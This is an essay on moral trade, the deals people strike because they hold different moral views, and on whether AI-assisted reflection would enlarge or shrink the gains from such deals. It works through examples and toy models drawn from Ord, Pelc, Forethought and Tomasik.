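# Whether AI-assisted reflection would enlarge or shrink the gains from moral trade

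## Moral trade and AI-assisted reflection

The philosopher Toby Ord introduced the idea of moral trade in *Moral Trade* (2015), defining it as an exchange made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. The parties differ over what is right, or over what would make the world better, and each thinks the deal serves their own moral view better than no deal would. Ordinary trade relies instead on differences in what people own, need or like, as when two children swap packed lunches and each prefers the lunch they end up with.

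Advanced AI could help people examine their moral views before or while they negotiate such deals. If their views change, the deals available to them change too. The gains from moral trade could grow or shrink, depending on how reflection changes them.

### Ord's two cases

Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of animals in the meat industry. She gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Her friend Paul gives 10 percent of his income to such charities and mostly eats meat, which he finds a bit more convenient. He doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty. Either can end the arrangement at any time, and once a year they ask each other how it is going. Neither would have made this change without the agreement. By changing his diet, Paul raises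 several hundred dollars a year for a cause he cares about, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

People can trade even on an issue where they want opposite things. In Ord's other case, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity fighting a bill in Congress, and her coworker Christopher is about to give the same amount to a gun-control charity supporting it. An onlooker points out that the two gifts will cancel out. Both would rather see the $2,000 go to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity they think well of, so they send it there instead.

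The two planned gifts don't have to be equal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he could cancel $1,000 of it against Rebecca's gift and still send $9,000 to gun control. They also don't have to agree on how effective the charities are. Suppose each thinks their own side's lobbyists are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then values the two opposed gifts together at the same as $500 to their own cause, and the alternative is $2,000 to Oxfam. The deal is still worth making for anyone who thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own lobbyists.

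A few people have tried moral trade in practice. During the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched voters in different states who wanted to swap votes, typically a supporter of Al Gore in a safe state with a supporter of Ralph Nader in a swing state. In 2012, a site called Repledge offered to match donations to the two main parties against each other and pass the money to charities. It closed before any such trade went through, and Ord presumes this was because of unresolved legal questions.

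In all these cases, the gains from trade are how much better the deal is, by each party's own values, than the no-deal outcome, which is what would happen if the parties did not agree. Victoria measures her gain against a world in which Paul goes on eating meat. She therefore has to believe that he was not about to stop anyway, and he has to believe that she would not have made her donations anyway. Ord calls this kind of confidence counterfactual trust.

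### What belongs to moral trade, and what is persuasion

Ord calls a moral trade pure when both parties regard the result as morally better. Victoria and Paul's arrangement qualifies, although each also makes a small personal sacrifice. If Victoria instead paid a stranger to stop eating meat, the trade would be mixed, because she would gain morally and the stranger would gain money. The distinction matters for reflection because the stranger could accept a mixed trade without having any view about animals, as long as the payment was high enough.

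Some deals between people who disagree morally are not moral trades. If the directors of two charities exchange a car for a website redesign, they can trade because they need different things, not because their moral views differ. Even people who hold the same moral theory can make a moral trade. Two mothers may both believe that a parent owes special care to her own children. They then have duties to different children, and Ord counts that as a difference they could trade on.

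In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2025) defines moral trade more narrowly than Ord does, requiring each party to care how the other behaves. Pelc imagines a Jewish and a Christian colleague who swap shifts so that each can keep their own holy days. Neither cares what the other observes, so Pelc classifies the swap as conventional trade. Ord's definition counts it as moral trade.

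Pelc's stricter test does show how trade differs from persuasion. Someone who likes blueberries has reason to be glad that the neighbours prefer raspberries, because it leaves more blueberries and someone to swap with. Moral disagreement gives people no such reason to be glad. Pelc describes a vegetarian who gives up proprietary software for a year in return for an open-source advocate giving up meat. Both gain, but the vegetarian would have preferred the advocate to come to agree about meat. Unlike persuasion, trade changes what people do without changing what they value, so the disagreement remains.

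The value a deal adds is therefore different from the quality of the final outcome. Pelc compares two imaginary populations. In the first, everyone shares a single moral concern. In the second, each person has a different concern, is indifferent to everyone else's, and can trade without friction. Pelc argues that both populations reach the same total moral satisfaction, since everyone gets full cooperation from everyone else. Moral trade adds nothing in the first population, which has nothing to trade, but produces nearly all of the satisfaction in the second. Judging by the gains from trade alone would wrongly suggest that the second population is better off.

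The same thing can happen to Victoria and Paul. Suppose an argument convinces Paul that animals matter, and he gives up meat without the deal. The deal would now add nothing, because Victoria gets the result she wanted and keeps her 1 percent. The poverty charities, which Paul still cares about, receive several hundred dollars a year less than they would have under the deal.

Trade may also change people's moral attitudes. Ord draws on Aristotle's idea that people become compassionate by acting compassionately, even for the wrong reasons, so Paul might develop some real concern for animals after a year of being vegetarian as part of a trade. In *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, a later version of the paper, Pelc makes the milder suggestion that trading with moral opponents may make people more tolerant of them.

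### What AI could add to reflection

AI-assisted reflection means using AI to examine, and perhaps revise, one's moral views. The AI's help could range from looking up a fact to simulating a lifetime of thought.

Correcting factual beliefs is the most modest kind of AI-assisted reflection. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects on society. Good enough evidence would end that dispute, but not every dispute. Better data on the effects of a gun-control bill might well change Christopher's view, because he worries about the harm guns cause, and affect Rebecca's much less, because she believes in a right to bear arms.

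AI could also expose inconsistencies. Forethought has in mind errors that people recognize as soon as someone points them out. For example, a person who condemns cruelty to dogs because dogs feel pain, but has never objected to how farmers keep pigs, may find under questioning that the two attitudes conflict. They could then resolve the conflict either by objecting to the treatment of pigs or by no longer condemning cruelty to dogs.

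Forethought also thinks it very likely that AI will eventually reason about ethics better than any human can, and will raise considerations that people might never have thought of. The most extreme form of AI-assisted reflection is simulated deliberation, which nobody can do today. With enough computing power, each person could run billions of simulations of what they would think after millions of years of reflection, using different starting points and methods.

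Existing tools are small. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, gave people seven minutes with a chatbot that asks questions and is instructed not to push a view. It prompts users to state their position, separate what they know from what they are assuming, and work out how an opponent might reason. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more combative prototype called CONSIDER. One AI agent draws out the user's belief, their reasons for it and how strongly they hold it. Another writes a profile of a coherent opposing view. A third argues for that view and tries to pin down whether the disagreement is over facts or over which values come first. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) proposes gentler everyday aids, such as recommendation systems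 trained on what users endorse on reflection rather than on what holds their attention.

These tools have different aims, which are likely to affect their results. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues contrast chatbots whose designers count it a success when users move toward the middle of an opinion scale with artificial moral advisers, which help people reason better from principles they already hold. CONSIDER's designers instead want users to understand their own values and the opposing ones, whether or not anyone changes position. They also warn that movement on a scale is hard to interpret. A person who moves from 7 to 4 after a chat with an AI may have reconsidered, or may just be tired or deferring to something that sounds authoritative.

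AI might also help moral traders by improving the bargaining itself. Forethought expects AI delegates to search for deals that people would never have spotted, and AI to make contracts far easier to enforce. That could enlarge the gains without changing anybody's values, so the effect should be counted separately from that of reflection.

### Reflecting and acting on the result

A person can learn what they would value after long reflection and still not act on it. Forethought gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner, who might strongly suspect that after countless years of ethical thought they could no longer justify putting their partner's interests ahead of a stranger's. Few people would cancel the gift. They may find the version of themselves giving this advice alien, and its arguments may be hard to understand. Forethought compares explaining those arguments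 to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

People may also limit from the start which of their views they use AI to examine. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is mistaken, and Forethought expects many people to use AI in the same way. An environmentalist or a religious believer might welcome any amount of reflection that doesn't question their founding commitment. Others may want advice only on how to get more for themselves.

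Reflection affects the gains from moral trade only to the extent that people adopt its results, because people negotiate based on the values they are prepared to act on. If an AI tells Paul that his wiser self would care about animals and he is unmoved, he will still want Victoria's 1 percent before he gives up meat, and the trade between them is unchanged.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out a drawback of reflecting before bargaining. Some deals, like insurance against lightning, are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out. Reflection that settles an open moral question may therefore remove the chance to make a deal about it.

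### Four possible results

Reflection may make the parties' values converge. They would then presumably have less need to trade, and none once they fully agreed. For example, if Paul stops eating meat because he thinks he should, Victoria no longer needs to offer him anything in exchange for stopping.

Clarification leaves the values different but makes each party surer of what it values and how much, so one would expect better deals. Victoria might find that factory-farmed chicken troubles her most, and Paul might find that he would hardly miss chicken but would hate to give up fish. They could then agree that Paul will give up chicken but keep eating fish, which would give Victoria most of what she wants with less sacrifice from him.

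Divergence, in which the parties' values become less alike, can rule out some deals. If Christopher came to believe that Oxfam does more harm than good, he and Rebecca would lose the one charity that made their bargain work. But moral trade depends on difference, so more difference doesn't always mean less trade. Pelc locates the danger in political polarisation, which ties previously separate issues to a single partisan divide. This leaves opponents with fewer issues on which one side cares a lot and the other very little.

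The last result is hardened conviction, a moral view that its holder refuses to bargain over. Victoria might decide that haggling over an animal's life is itself wrong. She would then make no deal, at least on that issue. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues list a related risk for their own prototype, which they call the entrenchment paradox. When people feel that an argument attacks who they are, hearing it can strengthen the belief it was meant to make them reconsider.

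These first guesses have to be tested against the way gains from trade are measured and against evidence of what reflection does to people. The experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that reflection will have several effects at once. Its 1,173 American participants rated policies such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, so the experiment bears more directly on political opinions than on basic values. Of those who reflected with the AI, 30.1 percent changed their rating, compared with 17.4 percent of those who watched an unrelated video. People who reflected alone in writing ended up with slightly more extreme positions than the video group. The participants then talked in groups of three. The gap between the most distant members of each group narrowed in every condition, and it narrowed most among those who had reflected with the AI.

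Reflection can also have different effects on different issues for the same two people. Victoria and Paul might come to agree about how much they owe the world's poor, understand better why they disagree about fish, and discover that one of them will not discuss abortion on any terms. In their original bargain, Paul agreed to be vegetarian in exchange for Victoria's donation to the poor. If reflection made Victoria more willing to give to the poor for their own sake, Paul would gain less from the deal, even if she valued his vegetarianism more than before.

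## How large the gains are and by whose values they are measured

Ord uses a diagram to show when two people can gain from a moral trade. Each point is an option, a combination of things the two people could do, separately or together. Its height is its score on the first person's moral view, and its distance to the right is its score on the second person's. An option is Pareto optimal if no other option scores higher on one view and at least as high on the other. These options make up the Pareto frontier, which lies along the upper right edge of the cloud of points.

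One point is the no-deal outcome. Either person can refuse a deal, so they will only agree on options above and to the right of this point. An option's height above the no-deal point is the first person's gain, and its distance to the right is the second person's gain. Ord calls these distances the moral surplus.

The cloud slopes upward if the two views are closely aligned, because options that score well on one tend to score well on the other, and downward if the views are opposed. Gains can be small even with an upward slope, because people who agree may already be doing what both think best, which leaves no option above and to the right of the current one. Gains are also possible when the cloud slopes downward. For example, Rebecca and Christopher disagreed about guns, but both rated a joint gift to Oxfam above two gifts that cancelled each other out.

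Sometimes every available trade would leave one person worse off than no deal. Ord imagines two people who normally spend Sunday afternoon on separate moral projects. They would achieve more by working together, but each would rather carry on alone than join the other's project. Suppose each scores working alone at 5, working together on their own project at 9, and working together on the other's project at 4. A coin toss between the two joint projects is then worth 6.5 to each on average, which is better than the 5 from working alone. If the same choice comes up every week, they can take turns. Alternatively, the person whose project they choose could redirect some charitable giving to the other's preferred charity. Ord expects this to work better than the coin toss in most cases.

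The two axes have no common unit, and Ord doubts that gains can sensibly be added up across different moral views. If the outcome were 10 percent better on every view, that figure would be a rough measure of the overall gain. If the percentages differed, someone would have to decide how to weight the views, and many moral theories have no place for such numbers at all. A person's score can therefore show how much that person gains, but it can't be compared with another person's to show who gains more.

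### Exchanging concessions

In a simple example with invented numbers, Victoria values a year of Paul's vegetarian diet at 10 and loses 4 by donating. Paul values her donation at 8 and loses 3 by following the diet. If they trade, Victoria gains 10 − 4 = 6 and Paul gains 8 − 3 = 5.

They could also exchange only part of what each has to offer. If Paul changes a fraction *x* of his diet and Victoria gives a fraction *y* of the donation, she gains 10*x* − 4*y* and he gains 8*y* − 3*x*. Victoria benefits as long as *y* is less than 10/4 of *x*, and Paul benefits as long as *y* is more than 3/8 of *x*. Both can benefit only if 3/8 is less than 10/4, or equivalently, if 3 × 4 is less than 10 × 8. So a deal exists when the product of what the two people receive (here 80) is greater than the product of what they give up (here 12).

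This test does not require a common unit. If Victoria doubled all her numbers, the products would become 160 and 24, and the answer would be the same. The test also finds deals that a straight swap would miss. If the whole donation cost Victoria 12, swapping it for the whole diet would leave her 2 worse off. But the products would be 80 and 36, so some deal must benefit both. Trading half the donation for the whole diet would give her a gain of 4 and Paul a gain of 1.

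Pelc explains such deals by comparative advantage, the principle that each side should supply what it can provide while giving up relatively little. The two sides may care about the same thing, as long as they weigh it differently. Through the Amazon Fund, Norway and other wealthy countries pay to reduce deforestation in Brazil. Brazilian farmers may also value the forest, but they give it less weight relative to income than the donors do. Pelc expects this kind of trade to continue until both sides place the same value on further preservation relative to income, leaving no further gains from trade.

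The same rule holds when the parties divide resources between their aims. Treutlein (2023) points out in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that both can gain whenever they trade off one party's aims against the other's at different rates. In one example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's aims is worth 1 to her. Bob's returns diminish, so an amount *r* spent on his aims is worth √(2*r*) to him, calculated separately for her spending and his and then added. If each spends everything on their own aims, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. If Alice then moves 1 unit to Bob's aims and Bob moves 2 to hers, she gets 11 and he gets about 3.9.

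### Hybrid goods and the twofold limit

Two groups can also gain by finding one use of their resources that suits them both, which Forethought calls a hybrid good. If one group cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, Forethought suggests they might build a society whose members are very blissful and very wise.

In a second invented model, two parties each control one unit of resources. Each values its own favourite use of a unit at 1, the other party's favourite use at *s*, and a hybrid good at *h*. Without a deal, each spends its unit on its own favourite and gets 1 + *s*. If they agree to spend both units on the hybrid good, each gets 2*h*, a gain of 2*h* − 1 − *s*.

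| Value of the other's use (*s*) | Value of the hybrid good (*h*) | No deal | Deal | Gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

In the second row, neither party cares about what the other would do alone, and the hybrid good is 90 percent as good as each party's favourite. The deal raises each party's total from 1 to 1.8. A perfect hybrid good, with *h* = 1, would raise it to 2. The value of *h* cannot be higher than 1, because a party that preferred the hybrid good to its favourite use would already be producing it. So if two parties have equal resources, no interest in each other's projects, and values on which twice the resources do twice the good, a deal can at most double what each gets.

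Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) reaches the same limit with an example of two people who own a galaxy each, one devoted to pleasure and the other to freedom. To gain a hundredfold in this way, people would need a single good that was close to the best possible on 100 different value systems, and Forethought doubts that one usually exists. In a different kind of deal, very large groups can gain far more by jointly funding something they all care about a little.

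The limit is different when the parties have unequal resources. Suppose one party has 1 unit and the other has 9, and each values a hybrid good at 0.9 per unit. Putting all 10 units into the hybrid good would give each party 9, which is nine times what the smaller party started with but no gain for the larger one. The larger party would have a reason to agree if it kept some units for its own favourite use. For example, if it contributed only 5 of its 9 units, it would get 9.4 and the smaller party would get 5.4.

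A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Modeling Moral Trade in Antibiotic Resistance and Alternative Proteins*, works through a more realistic case with hypothetical figures. Two teams at a grant-maker have $1 million each. The animal welfare team thinks a campaign against one chicken producer would be 92 percent as good as its favourite campaign. The global health team thinks the same campaign would be 12 percent as good as its own favourite charity, because healthier breeds need fewer antibiotics and so contribute less to drug resistance. The two percentages total more than 100, so both teams can gain by splitting the $1 million cost. If the animal team pays 90 percent and the health team 10 percent, each ends up with 10.2 units of value, compared with 10 without cooperation.

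That is a gain of 2 percent, compared with 80 percent in the model. The post suggests that such trades are rare because few projects do well enough by the standards of two worldviews. Its calculation also assumes that each team puts no value on the other's usual work. If the health team already cared somewhat about chickens, it would lose something whenever the animal team moved money away from its own favourite campaign.

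### Linear and satiable values

The twofold limit applies to linear values, on which twice the resources always do twice the good. Total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, are a standard example. Satiable values can be almost fully satisfied with limited resources. Someone who just wants humanity to survive, or one beautiful valley left alone, has satiable values.

Values with diminishing returns fall between the two. Each extra unit of resources does less good than the one before, which makes a deal possible even without a hybrid good. Suppose two parties have one unit each, and each splits its unit equally between the two sets of aims. With linear values, each party gets half of its full value from each unit, for a total of 1, the same as before the deal. If value rises with the square root of resources, half a unit provides about 71 percent of the value of a whole one.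 Each party then gets about 1.41 from the two halves, a gain of 41 percent.

Treutlein's formulas for two equally common groups give the same figure. If value rises with the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling adds the same amount, the gain is about 70 percent when each party has 100 units to spend and about 93 percent when each has a billion. These gains arise only if returns diminish separately in each party's territory, as they might for someone who wants a nature reserve in every country. Someone who wants only one reserve can build it at home and doesn't need another elsewhere.

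When some people's values are satiable, resources can be divided so that each group gets most of what it wants. Forethought imagines that most people would be content with a common-sense utopia, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the utilitarians took all the other reachable galaxies, both groups would get nearly the best future they could imagine. The utilitarians would still need to offer something in return, perhaps resources near Earth, which some groups may value more than distant galaxies.

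Diminishing returns also make the exact division less important when cooperation creates much new wealth. The essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* illustrates logarithmic value with money, in which going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts for as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Drexler's talk of the same title compares a 50 percent increase in resources with a thousandfold one. If two parties start with 1 unit each and one takes 90 percent of the new total, a 50 percent increase leaves the other with 0.3, and that party would have done better to refuse. A thousandfold increase leaves it with 200, and most of the benefit on a logarithmic scale comes from cooperating at all.

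Satiable values may have less influence in the future than they do now. Forethought argues that extremely rich people will quickly meet their satiable wants and spend the rest of their wealth on any linear wants they have. It also thinks that reflection with superintelligent AI could make linear moral views more common. If so, reflection could reduce the gains available to two parties even if their aims stayed equally far apart, because it would be harder for them to satisfy each other with few resources. They could still gain from a hybrid that does well by both views, but Forethought considers one unlikely if each view's most efficient use of resources is very specific.

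### What would happen without a deal

In the model of hybrid goods, a party that refuses the deal still controls its own unit. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) considers a harsher alternative to a deal, in which two sides race to build the first artificial general intelligence and the winner controls the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so with even odds each can expect 50.

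The two sides could compromise instead. The welfarists might remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals do not depend on. They would keep some of every species, and could add robot animals or simulations that do not suffer. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this result at about 60, so each would gain 10 compared with the contest.

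For parties with linear values, an even chance of controlling everything is worth the same as certain control of half. Tomasik therefore treats a contest for control as if each side already owned a share equal to its chance of winning. If the sides' aims are completely separate and no hybrid good would serve both, an agreement to divide the resources gains them nothing, unless the contest itself would have wasted resources.

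The difference is much larger with satiable values. Suppose each side needs only a tenth of all resources to reach 100. Dividing everything equally would give both sides 100, while a contest would give each an expected 50. An agreement to divide equally gains each side 50 if they would otherwise have fought, and nothing if they would have divided peacefully anyway. Some parties might prefer to fight. Tomasik gives the example of someone who believes the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. Half the available matter would then produce only a quarter of the value, so an even chance of getting all of it would be better.

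Relative power changes the baseline too. Tomasik considers a case where the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning and the welfarists 20 percent. He applies the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the option with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The ecologists end up with about 88 and the welfarists with about 34, gains of 8 and 14. With even odds and the same options, the welfarists would end up with about 61, a gain of 11, so they would gain less from the deal but be much better off overall.

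Threats can exaggerate the gains still further. In a game that Treutlein constructs, two players who pursue their own aims get 3 points each. If they bargain under threats instead, failure to agree would leave the first player with −3 and the second with 2. The Nash solution then gives the first player 2.5, which is a gain of 5.5 over the threatened outcome but less than the 3 they would have had without threats. Forethought gives the example of Alice threatening to mistreat animals unless Bob, who cares about animals, hands over resources. If he hands them over, he prevents the mistreatment, but from his point of view the world would have been better without Alice in it.

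People might also worsen the baseline in order to sell improvements. Ord points out that someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start eating it in the hope that others will pay them to stop. The trade would appear to benefit the people who pay if the gain were measured from the week after the person started eating meat, but they would have paid only to restore the situation that existed before.

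### Potential gains, realised gains and the final outcome

Potential gains are what the parties could get from trade if bargaining used no resources and always succeeded. Realised gains are what they get from the trades they make. In the model with a hybrid good worth 0.9, the potential gain is 0.8 for each party. If finding the deal and checking that both sides kept to it used up a fifth of their resources, they would have 1.6 units left, worth 1.44 to each party, so each party's realised gain would be 0.44. Ord warns that negotiation can waste much of the potential gains. Forethought adds that realised gains depend on whether suitable institutions exist and whether people accept trades that would improve the world by their own values.

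Neither kind of gain measures how good the final outcome is. The second and fourth rows of the table both end at 1.8 after the deal, although the gain is 0.8 in the second and 0.3 in the fourth. The parties in the fourth row start from a better position because each already places some value on what the other does alone. They would also lose less if they failed to reach a deal.

According to Forethought, what ultimately matters is how good the world is after trade, judged by the correct moral view. People who are unsure which view is correct also have reason to care how much most views gain. These two measures can differ, because the correct view might have few supporters or none. Two parties could both gain from a trade that damages something neither of them cares about. Ord accepts that moral trade could make the world worse in this way, but thinks it unlikely overall. He thinks that people's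 moral beliefs are probably near the truth, if there is one, and that many trades will also please people who took no part in them.

### Values before and after reflection

Reflection can change the values people use to judge a deal. Suppose Victoria reflects and decides that animals matter much less than she had thought, so that she now values Paul's diet at 1 instead of 10. If the other numbers in the exchange stay the same, the product of what she and Paul would receive is now 8 and the product of what they would give up is 12, so no deal is possible. Victoria has missed a gain of 6 by her old values, but by her new values she has avoided an exchange that would have left her 3 worse off.

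Nobody can simply add these two figures. Pelc mentions a similar difficulty in asking whether people would be better off with different tastes. Answering that question requires comparing one person's wellbeing across different sets of preferences, and orthodox economics has no clear way to do this. A fair comparison has to use the same set of values to score the outcome with reflection and the outcome without it.

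One reason to measure the gains by people's values from before reflection is that they hold these values when they decide whether to reflect. Tomasik recalls a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want to kill people and knows the pill would lead him to do it. He would be satisfied with his new values afterwards, but that gives him no reason to take the pill.

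People also tend to approve of the values they acquire through reflection. If an AI persuaded Victoria to want very little, she might report that she had nearly everything she wanted. Judged only by her new values, this would be a success even if the AI had manipulated her. Forethought raises a similar problem about moral progress: it is unsurprising that people shaped by modern values consider them an improvement. Forethought also points out that a person could reach different values depending on how much weight they give to their first intuitions, how they resolve contradictions, and how far they are willing to move from their starting views.

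One argument for measuring gains by the values people hold after reflection is that many people want to do what is best, even if it differs from what they now believe. Forethought distinguishes a person who wants to help the poor from one who wants to do whatever is best and currently believes that this means helping the poor. The second person would change course on learning that something else was better. Judging their gains by a belief they now regard as mistaken would hold them to a view they never wanted to keep if it was wrong. On some accounts of morality, the better outcome is by definition the one that an idealised version of the person would prefer, which makes the values reached through good reflection the right measure.

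It therefore matters how the values changed. Tomasik argues that persuading an open-minded person with evidence, logic or clear thought experiments does them a service, but that using ominous music and smear tactics does not. People disagree, though, about which methods are legitimate. Tomasik imagines a farmer who supports slavery and does not want anyone to change his mind, even with good arguments. Persuading him is technically a harm by his current values, but it might be a great benefit by the values he would hold afterwards. Victoria's case is easier if she asked the AI to help her work out how much animals matter. Her old values then give her a reason to accept an answer she reached through good arguments, even though it ends the deal with Paul, but no reason to accept one she reached because the AI wore her down.

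## When reflection brings values together

If reflection led people to agree completely on impartial aims, there would be no gains left from moral trade. Suppose Victoria and Paul reflect until they agree about everything that matters, and their shared aim is to reduce suffering, no matter whose it is or who prevents it. They would then rank all outcomes in the same order. If the best plan had Paul giving up meat and Victoria donating, both would want to carry it out, and neither would ask for anything in return. They might still swap favours because they have different skills or property, but Ord counts that as regular trade.

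Convergence may stop well short of that, and partial agreement can leave a great deal to trade.

### The same theory with different aims

Two people can hold the same moral theory and still want different things if the theory is agent-relative, meaning that the aims it gives a person depend on who that person is. Ord's example is a view that gives a special place to a person's own family. If Mary and Susan both hold it, each aims at the good of her own family.

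*Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat* (Hammerton 2020) discusses a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows what Mary and Susan could gain from a deal if both were mothers. Each can save either her own child from a lesser harm or the other's child from a greater one. Suppose the lesser harm counts as 2 and the greater as 3. Whatever the other does, each mother can spare her own child a harm of 2. Without an agreement, then, each protects her own child, and both children suffer 3. If they agree to protect each other's child instead, each child suffers only 2, so each mother gains 1.

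The blog post *solving prisoners dilemma* (2005) quotes Parfit's original wording, in which the parents cannot communicate. Real parents usually can, so they could make the deal. According to the post, versions of the dilemma with many people are extremely common. A population could therefore agree completely about what parents owe their children and still have many deals to make.

Duties not to harm people can create the same opportunity. In a case that Hammerton takes from the philosophers Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau, Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children unless someone intervenes. Each has a drug that could prevent one of their own killings or two of the other's. If each cares most about how many people they themselves kill, each takes their own drug and kills two children. If they treat each other instead, each kills one, so both better fulfil their duty not to harm people,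 and two more children live.

Reflection could end this kind of trade by leading people to revise their moral theory. Parfit proposed that when everyone defeats their own moral aims by following the same rule, each person should instead do what would be best for all, provided that enough others will do it too. Hammerton defends this revision, and mentions several philosophers who think common-sense morality already works this way. If Mary accepted it, she would protect Susan's child once she was assured that Susan would protect hers, and would no longer need an inducement.

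### Sharing some of each other's aims

In the model of hybrid goods, each party gains 2*h* − 1 − *s* from a deal, where *h* is the value of the hybrid good and *s* is again the value that each puts on the other's favourite use of a unit. As the two parties come to care about each other's projects, *s* rises, and for a given *h* the gain shrinks.

Suppose *s* is 0 and *h* is 0.9 before reflection. Each party gets 1 without a deal and 1.8 with one. Reflection then raises *s* to 0.8 and *h* to 0.95, so each party gets 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 without a deal and 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 with one. The gain from a deal has fallen from 0.8 to 0.1, although the value with a deal has risen from 1.8 to 1.9. Each party now gets as much without a deal as it got with one before reflection.

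The rise to 1.9 is hard to interpret because the scores before and after reflection are based on different values. If the parties build the same hybrid good in both cases, the world is the same and they have only become easier to please. The no-deal score also rises without any change in the world, since each party still spends its unit on its own favourite. Convergence has made things better only if the new values are better ones to judge by.

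Convergence also makes deals more fragile. Since *h* cannot exceed 1, the gain is at most 1 − *s*, which is 0.2 when *s* is 0.8. Before reflection, the deal in the example would have been worthwhile even if negotiating and enforcing it used up 44 percent of the parties' resources. Afterwards, using up little more than 5 percent would wipe out the gain.

But a move towards agreement increases the gain if it raises *h*, the value of the hybrid good, by more than half as much as it raises *s*. Suppose one group cares about bliss and another about wisdom, with *s* at 0 and *h* at 0.6, so that a deal adds 0.2. If the first group came to enjoy contemplation and the second came to see some point in joy, *h* might rise to 0.9 and *s* only to 0.2, which would raise the gain to 0.6.

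People can also come to care about the same subject without agreeing on what to do about it. Forethought imagines that Annie and Bob both value spiritual worship but worship different deities, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob seem to have more in common, but no act of worship would satisfy both. Either might do better by trading with Claudia, perhaps by building a temple in a forest she wants to protect. If reflection led Claudia to worship a third deity instead, her values would seem closer to theirs, but they could no longer make that trade.

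### Whether agreement is better than trade

Pelc argues that people with moral views would rather have others agree with them than trade with them, even if a perfect market let them complete every possible deal. People sometimes want others to share their tastes in ordinary markets too. For example, a messaging app is more useful when more people want to use it. But the app's users want others to join for practical reasons, whereas people with a moral conviction think that those who disagree are wrong.

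Pelc thinks this holds even for someone who seems to profit from the disagreement. Norway's stronger concern for the Amazon brings Brazil money for development. But if Brazil is weighing the forest against relieving poverty, it would do even better if Norway weighed them the same way and funded both in those proportions.

He imagines a benevolent dictator trying to maximise moral welfare. The dictator would first bring people's beliefs as close together as possible, even though this would leave less to trade. The dictator would then look for issues on which opponents do not clash, and finally arrange as many trades as possible. On this account, trade is a way to adapt to whatever disagreement remains.

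Trade does as well as consensus only in a population like the one Pelc imagines, where each person has a separate "pet issue". For example, three people might each care about avoiding meat, using only open-source software, or recycling, and each person's score is the number of people in the group who follow the practice they care about. If all three care only about avoiding meat, each scores 3 without a deal. If each cares about a different practice, each starts with a score of 1, from their own behaviour, and can reach 3 if they all agree to follow all three practices.

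This equivalence holds only if neither trading nor following someone else's practice is a burden. If each unfamiliar practice took 0.5 off a trader's total, the three traders would end up with 2 each. Pelc adds that people who all work on one issue may achieve more than people who spread the same effort over many. Separate pet issues are also less common where politics has tied moral questions together.

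Trade can rival consensus when people are exchanging changes in behaviour, because one person can follow three practices at once. But consensus has a large advantage when they are dividing resources such as money or galaxies, because a dollar given to one cause can't go to another. If each of the three people has $1,000 to give away and they all care about animals, animal charities get $3,000. If each has a different cause, no trade can get every cause more than $1,000, because they still have only $3,000 between them.

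### Whose view prevails

Pelc's moral traders want others to adopt *their* views, but nobody who begins to reflect can be sure of that result. In the invented numbers for Victoria and Paul, his diet is worth 10 to her and −3 to him, and her donation is worth 8 to him and −4 to her. The table scores the possible results by the values they held before reflecting.

| Result of reflection | What they do | Victoria's score | Paul's score |
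|---|---|---|---|
| No change, no deal | Neither acts | 0 | 0 |
| No change, and they trade | Paul gives up meat and Victoria donates | 6 | 5 |
| Only Paul changes, and comes to care about animals | Paul gives up meat | 10 | −3 |
| Only Victoria changes, and comes to care more about poverty | Victoria donates | −4 | 8 |
| Both change | Paul gives up meat and Victoria donates | 6 | 5 |

Victoria and Paul each do best if the other has a change of mind, as Pelc would predict, and worst if they change their own, which by their present values is worse than having no deal. If only one of them were to change, with equal odds of it being either, Victoria could expect an average of 3 and Paul 2.5, which is less than each would get by trading and keeping their values. Someone who wants to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, would score the results differently, because they would count their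 own change of mind as a discovery.

If both change, they do what they would have done under the deal, so the outcome is the same and trade has added nothing to it.

When only Paul changes, he loses the donation, which he has reason to regret even by his new values. Suppose he now values being vegetarian at 6 for the animals' sake. He gives up meat without being asked and scores 6 − 3 = 3. If he had made the same change under the deal, he would also have had the donation and scored 11. Compared with the deal, the animals are no better off and the poor are worse off. On a moral view that gives weight to both, the outcome is worse even though Paul's beliefs have improved.

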